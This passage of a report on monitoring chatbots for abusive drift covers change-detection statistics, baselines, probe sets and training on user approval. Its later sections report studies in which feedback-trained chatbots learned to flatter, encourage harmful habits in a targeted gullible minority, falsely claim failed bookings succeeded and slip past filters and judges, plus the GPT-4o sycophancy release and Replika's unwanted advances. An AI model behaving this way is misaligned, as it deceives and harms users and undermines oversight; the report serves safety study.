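and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold $a$. A short run might look like this.

| What the chatbot writes | Change in the sum | Sum afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One abusive response | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 500 harmless responses | −0.80 | 0.81 |
| One abusive response | +1.61 | 2.42 |
| 1,700 harmless responses | −2.72, but no lower than zero | 0 |

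About 1,000 harmless responses cancel one abusive response in the sum. At the normal rate of one abusive response in 2,500, the sum keeps returning to zero. If the rate rises to one in 500, the sum grows by a net 0.81 or so per abusive response. With a threshold of 13.8, the alarm comes after about 17 abusive responses, or 8,500 responses in all.

The floor at zero keeps the sum from becoming increasingly negative while the chatbot behaves normally. Otherwise, a later change would have to reverse that whole decline before anyone noticed it. The floor also removes the need to guess when the change began, because $W_n$ always equals the largest total given by any unbroken run of responses ending with the latest one.

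### How long a test must wait

A test for gradual change has a detection delay, which is the number of responses between a change and the alarm, and a false-alarm interval, which is the average number of responses between alarms when nothing has changed. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens both, so a developer who wants faster warnings must accept more false alarms.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, studied how good this trade-off can be. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, set out his result. Write $\gamma$ for the false-alarm interval. For very large $\gamma$, no test can guarantee an average delay shorter than about

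$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D(P_1 \,\|\, P_0)}$$

The quantity underneath is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions:

$$D(P_1 \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_x P_1(x)\,\ln\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

$D$ is the average score $Z$ of a response after the change, which measures how much evidence of the change a typical response supplies. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A test needs $\ln\gamma$ nats before it can stop, and each response supplies $D$ nats on average, so the delay is $\ln\gamma/D$ responses.

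Lorden measured the delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, which for Page's test is when the sum is at zero. He proved that Page's test reaches the limit if its threshold is $\ln\gamma$. Moustakides showed in 1986 that, for any false-alarm interval, Page's test is the best possible by Lorden's measure if its threshold gives exactly that interval.

If the developer accepts one false alarm per million responses, $\ln\gamma$ is 13.8. The table shows the formula's results for a sudden rise in abuse from 0.04 to 0.20 percent. The imperfect detector flags 66 percent of abusive responses and 1 percent of harmless ones.

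| Situation | Flagged before | Flagged after | Nats per response | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 0.04% | 0.20% | 0.0016 | about 8,500 |
| Imperfect detector | 1.026% | 1.130% | 0.00005 | about 270,000 |
| Imperfect detector, 2% of users affected | 1.0260% | 1.0281% | 0.00000002 | about 650 million |

For a chatbot that writes a million responses a day, these delays are about 12 minutes, six and a half hours, and nearly two years. The imperfect detector is so much slower because most of its flags are false, as the base-rate calculation for classifiers would suggest. A fivefold rise in abuse therefore raises the number of flags by only a tenth. In the last row, the abuse is confined to 2 percent of users, which could happen if a chatbot learned to treat a few people differently.

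Making false alarms rarer adds little delay by comparison. Lengthening the interval between them from one million responses to ten million adds about 1,400 responses to the delay with the perfect detector and 45,000 with the imperfect one. A developer who wants to catch drift sooner should therefore usually spend money on a better detector before accepting more false alarms.

Lorden's formula describes a limit, however, and the threshold $\ln\gamma$ is more cautious than it needs to be when each response carries little evidence. In that case, Page's test behaves almost like a continuous random walk, for which

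$$\text{false-alarm interval} \approx \frac{e^{a}-a-1}{D}, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{e^{-a}+a-1}{D}$$

By this approximation, a threshold of about 4 limits the imperfect detector to one false alarm per million responses and cuts the delay from 270,000 responses to about 60,000. Lowering the threshold doesn't help enough when 2 percent of users are affected. At one false alarm per million responses, the alarm would come after about 880,000 responses if abuse had risen and a million if it hadn't, so it would be almost no evidence of a rise.

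Splitting the users into groups can help with that case. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) surveys tests that watch many streams of data in parallel. Suppose a developer divides users into 50 equal groups by language and runs a separate test on each, and the affected users form one of the groups. That group's test needs about 270,000 of the group's responses, which arrive within about 13 million responses overall, instead of 650 million. The total false alarm rate stays within one per million responses. If the affected users are scattered across all the groups, splitting doesn't help.

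The test is much faster on other problems. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies it to detecting when a language model starts making things up in an answer, and estimates that each token (a word or part of a word) supplies about 3.5 nats. That is almost 70,000 times as much as a response supplies in the second row of the table. The estimate treats 33 measurements as independent, which may inflate it, but the difference is large enough to show why rare abuse is so hard to detect.

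### What the calculation assumes

These figures assume that the developer knows both abuse rates and that responses are independent of one another. Neither is likely to hold exactly.

If the developer designs the test for a rise to 0.20 percent and abuse only doubles to 0.08 percent, the test could miss the change for years. The sum climbs steadily only when more than about 0.1 percent of responses are abusive, and below that it keeps drifting back to zero. Lorden dealt with an unknown new rate by calculating the sum for every plausible rate and using the largest sum. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that Lorden and Pollak later proposed estimating the new rate from earlier observations, which takes less computing.

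Uncertainty about the normal rate lengthens the delay more. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) gives a bound on the delay when the distribution before the change is known only to belong to a set of candidates. The delay then depends on how much the new distribution differs from the closest candidate. In the second row of the table, if the developer knows only that the normal share of flagged responses is between 1.0 and 1.1 percent, a rise to 1.13 percent must be distinguished from 1.1 percent. The formula then gives a delay of 3.4 million responses instead of 270,000.

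Responses in a conversation also resemble each other. With the perfect detector, nine abusive responses in quick succession would push the sum past 13.8, and one user could provoke that many in a few minutes. Counting at most one abusive response per user per day would prevent this, but it would also hide repeated abuse of the same person. Lai extended Lorden's bound to some kinds of dependent data in 1998, but the developer must then work out how much evidence each response adds given the ones before it.

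### Moving and fixed baselines

Page's test compares the chatbot with a fixed normal rate. Many monitoring charts instead compare this week with last week, so the baseline moves. This is convenient because nobody has to decide what is normal, but it can miss slow drift completely.

Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 responses a week, reviewers find every abusive one, and abuse starts at 0.04 percent of responses and grows by 10 percent a week. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in the difference between two counts. For rare events, it is about the square root of the sum of the two counts. The table gives the expected counts and the size of the changes in standard errors.

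| Week | Abusive responses | Change from last week | Change from week 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | – | – |
| 1 | 44 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 59 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 78 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 126 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| 17 | 202 | 0.9 | 10.4 |

After 17 weeks, the chatbot is abusive five times as often as in week 0, yet no week-to-week change has reached even one standard error. A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard errors. The comparison with week 0 passes that threshold in week 7, when abuse has nearly doubled. If the developer relies on the imperfect detector's flags without checking them, the same comparison takes until week 20, when abuse has risen almost sevenfold.

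A test against a fixed baseline also raises alarms for acceptable changes, such as when the company opens the chatbot to a new country, adds a mode for writing crime fiction, or updates the classifier. Each time, somebody has to investigate and perhaps set a new baseline. If they set it carelessly, the test works like one with a moving baseline that is updated less often.

A developer can avoid this by also comparing the chatbot with its original release, and setting a limit on the total rise that no reset can change. The developer then has to accept any rate above that limit openly, rather than by approving a series of small increases.

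### Windows that set their own length

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed a compromise called ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent data and adjusts its length. According to *skmultiflow.drift detection.ADWIN*, part of the documentation for the programming library scikit-multiflow, ADWIN cuts the window in two at various points when new data arrives and compares the average of the older part with that of the newer part. If the averages differ by more than a calculated threshold at any cut, ADWIN reports a change and discards everything before the cut. Otherwise, the window keeps growing.

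In the 17-week example, this should work better than comparing neighbouring weeks, because the window eventually grows long enough to compare late weeks with early ones. The method also doesn't require guessing how fast the change will be, and Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on its false positive and false negative rates.

But ADWIN discards the good early data once it has reported a change. Bifet and Gavaldà designed it for learning programs that must adapt to changing data, for which old data is a hindrance. In abuse detection, the early data is the standard that the chatbot should still meet. If nobody acts on the first alarm, ADWIN compares later data with the worse rate and raises another alarm only if the rate rises further. An operator who uses ADWIN should therefore store the averages of the discarded data and add up all the rises it reports.

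### Tests that need no labels

All these tests need a person or program to decide which responses are abusive. Two-sample tests don't, because they only check whether two collections of text differ, such as a chatbot's old and new responses. A program first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then calculates how far apart the two collections are. To check whether that distance could be due to chance, it shuffles the texts between the collections thousands of times and recalculates the distance each time. If almost none of the shuffled distances is as large as the real one, the collections differ.

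Another version trains a model to predict which collection each text came from. If it is correct more than half the time on texts it wasn't trained on, something has changed, and the texts it is most confident about give a clue to what. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton found that two-sample tests can often detect a change in data if a program first compresses the data to fewer numbers.

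Rare abuse is hard to detect with this test too. If the collections differ only by a rise in abuse from 0.04 to 0.20 percent, even the best possible guesser would be right just 50.08 percent of the time, and showing that this is better than chance would take about 3.5 million test texts. But a new topic in the news or a trend toward shorter answers would trigger the test at once.

Some drift can't be detected from a chatbot's inputs alone, however much data there is. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) distinguishes virtual drift, a change in the inputs, from real drift, a change in the outcome for a given input. In the notation used earlier, virtual drift is a change in $p_t(x)$, and abusive drift is real drift, a rise in $a_t(x)$. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a short proof that inputs alone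 can't reveal real drift. If the mix of inputs stays the same, anything calculated from them will look the same too, however much the answers have changed. The paper also reports tests in two domains, where every measure changed by exactly zero. That result was certain in advance, so it checks the software more than the theory. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states the same limit, and adds that software can detect a mixture of real and virtual drift, since the inputs then change as well.

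A chatbot's operator can partly avoid this limit, because the logs also contain the chatbot's replies. A two-sample test on the replies can detect that their wording has changed, but it can't establish that the change is for the worse. Testing messages and replies separately can also miss a change in which replies follow which messages. For example, a chatbot might once have written "I agree" after 1 percent of messages, all of them remarks about the weather, and now write it equally often, but only after insults to a neighbouring village. If the messages and the replies each have the same distribution as before, separate tests can't detect this change, so the program has to turn each message and its reply into a single embedding.

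### When the baseline is already bad

Trolls can distort the baseline if they are active while a company collects the data for it. In the weekly example, a baseline week with 40 abusive responses puts the three-standard-error alarm threshold at 72. If trolls provoke 60 more abusive responses during that week, the threshold rises to about 147. A few people active for only one week can thus double the amount of abuse that the monitor tolerates afterwards.

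Trolls could also make the weekly counts vary more without changing their average. Some developers set the alarm threshold by how much the counts have varied in the past, so a group that alternates weeks of heavy abuse with quiet ones can make large swings look ordinary. With a moving baseline, trolls need no special tactic, because the abuse they add this week raises the baseline for the next.

If a company cleans the baseline with the same classifier that will monitor the chatbot, any abuse the classifier misses will stay in the baseline, just as it would in the training data. A sample that people have read is safer. A company can also collect the baseline before release, from testers it knows. But a baseline from BlenderBot 3's quiet trial would probably have set off an alarm in the first week after release, even if the chatbot had not changed.

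### Drift alerts for customer-service chatbots

In *High-quality Conversational Systems* (2022), Ackerman, Anaby-Tavor and colleagues, all at IBM, propose drift alerts for customer-service chatbots. The chatbots sort each request into a topic, such as a lost card, and then follow a set dialogue. The company establishes a baseline, either before release or from verified logs, and receives an alert when later logs differ significantly from it. The researchers also propose applying the same statistics to business measures, such as the share of conversations completed without a human agent.

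Drift here means changes in what customers ask and how they phrase it. For example, users of a COVID-19 chatbot asked about quarantine at first and about vaccines later. This is virtual drift, so the alerts wouldn't reveal abusive drift.

The paper reports no results for the alerts, because Ackerman and colleagues tested only the parts of their method that a company uses before release and left drift for later work. In one of those tests, on banking requests, the chatbot chose the right topic 85 percent of the time on average, but a program that searches for weak spots found a group of 30 requests, all of a similar difficulty, on which the chatbot was right only 63 percent of the time. Because a problem confined to a few inputs hardly changes an average, monitoring only the overall flag rate can miss abuse confined to a few users.

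### DriftGuard's five monitors

Xin and colleagues took up this problem in DriftGuard, which watches a toxicity classifier that moderates comments written by people. It wasn't built to monitor a chatbot, but an operator who relies on such a classifier has the same need to know when it stops working. DriftGuard compares a recent batch of comments with a reference batch through five monitors:

- The text monitor compares how often short strings of characters occur in the two batches.
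- The identity monitor looks for more attacks on people's race, religion or other group membership, using labels that people have supplied.
- The uncertainty monitor checks whether the classifier's probabilities have moved closer to 50 percent.
- The toxicity monitor checks whether the classifier rates more of the text as toxic.
- The missed-abuse monitor calculates what share of all comments are toxic ones that the classifier passed as harmless.

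An alarm from any monitor is enough to trigger an update. Xin and colleagues tried this on two changes. In one, they trained a classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a collection of comments by readers of news sites, and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. In the other, they trained it on 12,000 comments from a Jigsaw dataset and tested it on 3,000 texts from DynaHate, which people wrote to be hard for classifiers. The table gives the measured changes and marks each alarm with an asterisk. Some monitors use two measures.

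| Measure | Alarm above | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between texts | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Rate of identity attacks | 0.005 | +0.033* | no labels |
| Average identity-attack score | 0.01 | +0.031* | no labels |
| Uncertainty | 0.03 | +0.007 | +0.219* |
| Average toxicity probability | 0.03 | −0.001 | +0.141* |
| Share rated toxic | not given | −0.001 | +0.165* |
| Share of missed abuse | 0.005 | +0.012* | +0.131* |

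Xin and colleagues conclude that looking only at the overall text would have missed both changes. That is true at their threshold of 0.30, but they would have caught the DynaHate change at 0.25. They don't report how often any monitor would raise a false alarm, so we can't tell much from the thresholds about how well the monitors would work in practice.

In the Civil Comments column, however, all three measures that raised an alarm depended on human labels, and the four that need no labels raised none. In live use, labels would arrive late or not at all. Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes for labels, such as delayed human reviews or disagreement between models, but they didn't test any.

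Their figures also imply that about half of the test comments were toxic. If only 0.2 percent of a chatbot's responses were abusive, the missed-abuse monitor would be useless at its current setting. Even if the classifier went from catching all the abuse to catching none, missed abuse as a share of all responses would rise by only 0.002, less than half the rise needed to trigger the alarm.

After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains a small part of the classifier on 800 recent examples, favouring those the classifier is likely to get wrong. On DynaHate, this raised recall from 71 to 85 percent, compared with 82 percent after an update on randomly chosen examples. But judging from the accuracy figures, the classifier also flagged a larger share of harmless texts, up from roughly 63 to 71 percent. On Civil Comments, recall rose from 85 to 88 percent.

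### Probe sets

A probe set is a fixed list of inputs given to every version of the chatbot, so the developer won't mistake changes in the users for changes in the chatbot. The developer can also include many more hostile inputs than ordinary users would send.

A developer can detect abusive drift much sooner by sending the chatbot a steady stream of hostile inputs and applying Page's test to the answers. Poisoning 1 percent of BlenderBot's training conversations raised the rate of abusive answers to such inputs from 0.58 to 4.64 percent. At these rates, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 240 answers with a perfect detector. With the imperfect detector, the delay is about 800 answers, compared with 270,000 for ordinary traffic. Two people could read 240 answers in an afternoon, so the developer needn't rely on a classifier. The developer still needs to monitor real traffic for abuse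 that these inputs don't provoke.

Because each version gets the same inputs, the developer can also compare answers one by one. Suppose the old version gave 60 abusive answers out of 1,000 and the new one gives 80. If the developer compares only the two totals, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors, which could well be chance. But if 25 inputs went from a harmless answer to an abusive one and only 5 went the other way, the same difference of 20 is about 3.7 standard errors, because inputs that got the same kind of answer both times no longer add noise. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so some answers will switch even if nothing has changed. The developer can run the old version twice to see how many do.

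Chen, Zaharia and Zou made this kind of comparison well known with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. The share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21 to 5 percent, while the share for GPT-3.5 rose from 2 to 8 percent.

Their work also showed how a probe set can mislead. In the first version of the paper, they asked the models whether numbers were prime, using only numbers that were. GPT-4's accuracy collapsed between March and June. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeated the test with other numbers and found that GPT-4 had mostly switched from calling everything prime to calling nothing prime, and was bad at the task in both months. A probe set for abuse can mislead in a similar way if it contains only provocations, because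 a chatbot that refuses to answer anything will get a perfect score. The set should also include ordinary questions that deserve a proper answer.

Outsiders can use the same approach on models they reach only through a company's servers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts to Meta's original Llama models and to commercial services that host them, then applied a two-sample test to the answers. At 11 of 31 services, the distribution of answers differed measurably from that of the original models. This kind of test needs no labels and works with a handful of answers per prompt, but it shows only that a model has changed. Someone still has to read the answers to find out whether they have become abusive.

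Probe sets also become less useful over time. Users invent new insults and subjects, and if the prompts leak into the training data, the chatbot may learn to answer only those prompts well. A developer can replace a tenth of the prompts at each release and run both the outgoing and incoming prompts on the same version of the chatbot to measure how much the replacement alone changes the score. Chaining these comparisons keeps scores from different years roughly comparable, much as chaining keeps a price index comparable when what people buy changes. Each link adds some error, so it helps to keep a small core of prompts that never change and a working copy of the chatbot's first version.

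## Chatbots trained on user approval, 2024 to 2026

The tests described so far check for answers that a developer has already decided are bad. A company that trains its chatbot on user approval lets users partly decide which answers are bad, and the chatbot can then get worse while its ratings improve.

### How a vote changes a chatbot

As Meta did with hearts, a company can train a reward model on its users' votes. Let $r(x,y)$ be the model's estimate of how likely an answer $y$ in a conversation $x$ is to win approval. The company then adjusts the chatbot $\pi$ to increase

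$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward of the chatbot's answers. The second penalizes the chatbot for moving away from its starting version $\pi_0$, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula accounts for what is good for the user only as far as approval reflects it.

Companies usually combine approval with other rewards. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and compared weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for predicted hearts. The heart weight can change which answer training favours. For example, a company might add up the weighted scores, and a gushing answer might score 0.2 lower than a plain one on helpfulness but 0.6 higher on hearts. With a heart weight of 0.1, the gushing answer gains 0.06 from hearts but loses 0.14 on helpfulness, so training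 favours the plain one. Raising the heart weight to 0.3 increases the gain to 0.18, so training favours the gushing one.

Han and colleagues tested their three versions on real users of Meta's assistant, with at least a million prompts each. Hearts rose by 9.7 percent at the lower weight and 28 percent at the higher. Because hearts are rare, the 9.7 percent figure comes from about 1,100 hearts against 1,000, and the true increase could be anywhere from 1 to 19 percent. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship.

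The chatbot also started saying goodbye too often. People tend to send a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies with that word rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 percent at the lower weight and 2.8 percent at the higher, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. The helpfulness score fell by 4 percent at the lower weight and 16 percent at the higher, and the safety score also fell, although Han and colleagues write in their summary that helpfulness and safety held up.

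A needless goodbye is a trivial fault, but it arose without trolls, and ordinary safety tests wouldn't cover it. Han and colleagues also found that, over ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on their probe set closely tracked the hearts each version received (a correlation of 0.95). They suggest using this score to help decide which versions to release, but say it needs to be paired with separate checks for safety and accuracy because on its own it would mostly reward a positive tone.

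Votes are also a poor way to learn about abuse. In a survey reported in *Constraining Participation* (2024), ChatGPT users said they gave feedback mostly on how well the chatbot had performed and less often on harmful or biased answers, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harm. Even one ordinary user's votes can lastingly change what a model tells everyone, according to *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025).

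### When users reward what harms them

A user may approve of an answer because it agrees with them, or because its bad effects haven't appeared yet. They may also not know what the chatbot did, for instance if it says it booked a flight when the booking failed. Even a few such users can affect training.

Let $q$ be the probability, given everything in the conversation, that this user would reward a harmful answer. Let $G$ be the extra reward such an answer earns from a user who would, and $L$ the reward it loses with a user who wouldn't. On average, the harmful answer earns more than a proper one when

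$$qG>(1-q)L, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If $G$ and $L$ are equal, harmful answers raise the expected reward only if $q$ exceeds 50 percent. Suppose 2 percent of users would reward harmful answers. If nothing in a conversation distinguishes them from other users, $q$ is 2 percent for every user, and harmful answers lower the expected reward. But if a conversation contains a clue that is 100 times as common among these users as among others, $q$ rises to 67 percent, and harmful answers raise the expected reward. A chatbot then gets the highest reward by treating the two groups differently, however small the minority is.

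*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training finds this solution. A language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, answered them, and another language model rated each answer from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on these with KTO, a method that makes liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely without a separate reward model. They then repeated the cycle with each new version until ratings stopped rising.

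| Setting | Why simulated users approved | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | They wanted support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit, including drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking a ticket or table | They couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or discourage the booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | They enjoyed the result at first | Leave out the risks |
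| Politics | They liked agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot praised the plan and advised her on how to avoid getting caught.

In these first experiments, all users gave feedback that could teach the chatbot harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues then changed the personal-problem setting so that most users rewarded sound advice and as few as 2 percent rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. Notes shown to the chatbot described this minority as gullible or dependent on it. The chatbot learned to encourage those habits in the minority while giving nearly everyone else sound advice.

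The method of choosing training examples helps explain why the other 98 percent of users didn't outweigh the minority. Only the top sixteenth of conversations, or 6.25 percent, counted as thumbs up. If all the minority's conversations were in that group, 2 percent of users would supply almost a third of the positive examples. A real company that trains its chatbot only on feedback from people keen enough to vote could have the same problem.

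In further tests with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the chatbot learned to target gullible users without being told who was gullible. The notes differed only in that one group liked red and the other blue, and it learned to target the group that liked red. It learned this faster than in the original version, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful at first. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to infer the difference from the rest of the conversation, and it gave harmful answers in 75 percent of conversations with users who would reward them and 20 percent of those with users who wouldn't.

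A liking for red works here like the trigger words in the poisoning experiments of Weeks and colleagues, except that no attacker planted it. A developer who wrote a probe set full of vulnerable-sounding people would have missed this trigger, and no one could have known in advance to include it.

### What the tests missed, and which remedies backfired

Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on the trained chatbots. Two measure sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. One of these checks whether a user's guess changes the chatbot's answer to a quiz question, and the other checks whether the chatbot's praise for a poem or argument depends on the user's opinion of it. In the third test, the chatbot completes 400 unfinished sentences 25 times each, and Perspective scores the results. Scores often hardly changed even when all users had given harmful feedback, and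 they were the same as before training when only 2 percent had.

This isn't surprising for toxicity, because warm encouragement to steal contains nothing rude. The sycophancy results are more troubling, because sycophancy was close to the actual fault. The harmful behaviour also carried over to subjects outside the training conversations, and a chatbot trained to give bad advice also lied about bookings.

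A language model acting as a judge did better when given conversations like those used in training. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, recognised most open encouragement of harm and extreme political agreement, but it missed many conversations in which the chatbot nudged users more subtly. It also didn't count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless its input showed that the user was gullible. An outside auditor without access to the kinds of conversation in which the behaviour occurs would have even more trouble detecting it.

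Reading the chatbot's reasoning was little help. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though it often also wrote that it was willing to manipulate the user. The researchers needed an extreme instruction to get detailed reasoning, and they caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

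The researchers also tried two kinds of remedy. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data, they did little to reduce the harm. They did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the chatbot safer.

The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale, and a version that used the removed answers as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to make users doubt whether they wanted to go, for instance by mentioning the weather. GPT-4o-mini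 missed this even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the booking tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

This is a predictable result of training on the best-rated answers that pass a filter. If harmful answers earn higher ratings, the ones the filter misses will be among the best rated, so each round of training teaches the chatbot to produce more of them. In the personal-problem setting, the conversations that passed the filter looked mostly harmless, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases. Williams and colleagues didn't test replacing bad answers with considerate ones. When Cheruvu and colleagues tried this on abusive training data, it worked better than deletion.

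All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The booking tool always failed, and risky choices tended to turn out pleasantly, which they admit is unrealistic. They reasonably argue that a small minority of real users voting this way would be enough to cause the same behaviour. They also found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one small model. But simulations can't show how many real people vote this way, or whether their votes would stand out as clearly among millions of others.

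Some evidence from real people supports the basic mechanism. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human ratings made a model better at persuading people that its wrong answers were right. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) includes an experiment in which no users want anything harmful. The simulated users give only general praise or harmless preferences about communication, and they accept refusals without objection, while the researchers keep updating the model on this feedback. The paper's title claims that a model trained repeatedly on its own outputs can gradually start to behave badly even when the process looks benign. This related work uses a different training method, so it doesn't replicate the targeting of a vulnerable minority.

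### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered its users. The model wasn't abusive, but OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The case is relevant to abusive drift because OpenAI's checks failed to catch a harmful change in the behaviour of a chatbot with 500 million weekly users.

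On 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May, it described a more complicated cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that the user votes probably made the shift worse.

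That account fits the weighted example above, in which an added reward outweighs an older one. But OpenAI called it an early assessment and gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the votes.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automatic tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests a version had to pass measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems.

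OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The new version did well, but OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people use the chatbot. The model had been trained partly to earn more thumbs up, so a good result mainly showed that the training had worked. To find out whether the change was good for users, OpenAI needed a measure that wasn't also part of the reward.

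The only warning came from some of the expert testers who chat with each new model. They said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly mention flattery. OpenAI had to choose between their unease and the favourable numbers, and it launched the model.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, while many users shared screenshots of the flattery, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports. By Sunday, OpenAI was sure that something was wrong, though it doesn't say which signal convinced it. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault was much easier to spot than the one in the simulations because it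 appeared in conversations with ordinary users, who could compare the new version with the one they had used a few days earlier.

OpenAI then changed its release rules so that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates with their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch.

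Giving testers the power to stop a release is probably the most useful of these changes, because it doesn't require anyone to have predicted the fault. The new sycophancy tests may help less, since scores on the public ones changed little in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Volunteers may be more enthusiastic than other users, and if OpenAI mainly asks whether they like the new version, it will repeat the weakness of the A/B test. Its earlier promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would address some answers that please people now and harm them later, but not harmful answers that people remain happy with.

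### Unwanted sexual advances from Replika

Replika, a companion chatbot whose users can vote on its messages, has behaved in ways closer to abuse than GPT-4o's flattery. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 English reviews of the app from the US Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and long reviews and kept the 35,105 that a program rated negative. GPT-3.5 identified 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot, and human readers confirmed 800. The readers didn't read all the reviews that GPT-3.5 had passed over, so the number of missed complaints is uncertain.

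Of the 800 reviews, 22 percent described advances that continued despite the user's objections, and 13 percent described unwanted sexual pictures or requests for photos. About 12 percent complained that the chatbot began a romantic or sexual exchange and then offered a paid subscription to continue it. In 11 percent, the app's safeguards failed, and the advances continued after users had downvoted messages, told the chatbot to stop or chosen a non-romantic relationship. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

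*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) also found that Replika continued making advances after users clearly refused them. The two studies are good evidence that the behaviour occurred, but they don't show how often it did. People with a complaint are more likely to write a review, and neither study had a way to count the conversations that went well.

Reviews also can't establish that Replika learned this behaviour from its users. It is possible, because its chief executive wrote in August 2021 that the app was using an in-house version of the language model GPT-2, trained further on user feedback. One reviewer also thought that people had corrupted the chatbot by talking to it. But the company changed much else over those years. It adopted GPT-2 in March 2020, gained access to the larger GPT-3 in June, and stopped using GPT-3 around January 2021. In September 2022, it let the chatbot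 send selfies, including erotic ones from female avatars, and it extended these to male avatars in December.

Complaints peaked that same December, at 2.97 percent of the month's reviews. (The study's text gives the date as December 2023, but its data end two months earlier.) They fell sharply after the company restricted erotic role play in early 2023. This timing suggests product features caused much of the rise. Some users also reported advances within the first few messages, before their own votes could have had any effect, though other people's votes could already have shaped the chatbot.

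It is also unclear why the downvotes failed. Votes may have had little influence on the chatbot, or many other people's approval may have outweighed one person's downvotes. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that Replika's main users are young men, a group more inclined to start offensive conversations with chatbots, and warn that training on their feedback could make Replika unsuitable for others. In that case, a majority's honest approval would harm a minority, the reverse of the 2 percent experiment. The company could test this by running a probe set of friendly messages on each stored version, then retraining one version with and without the votes.

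### The European rule on feedback loops

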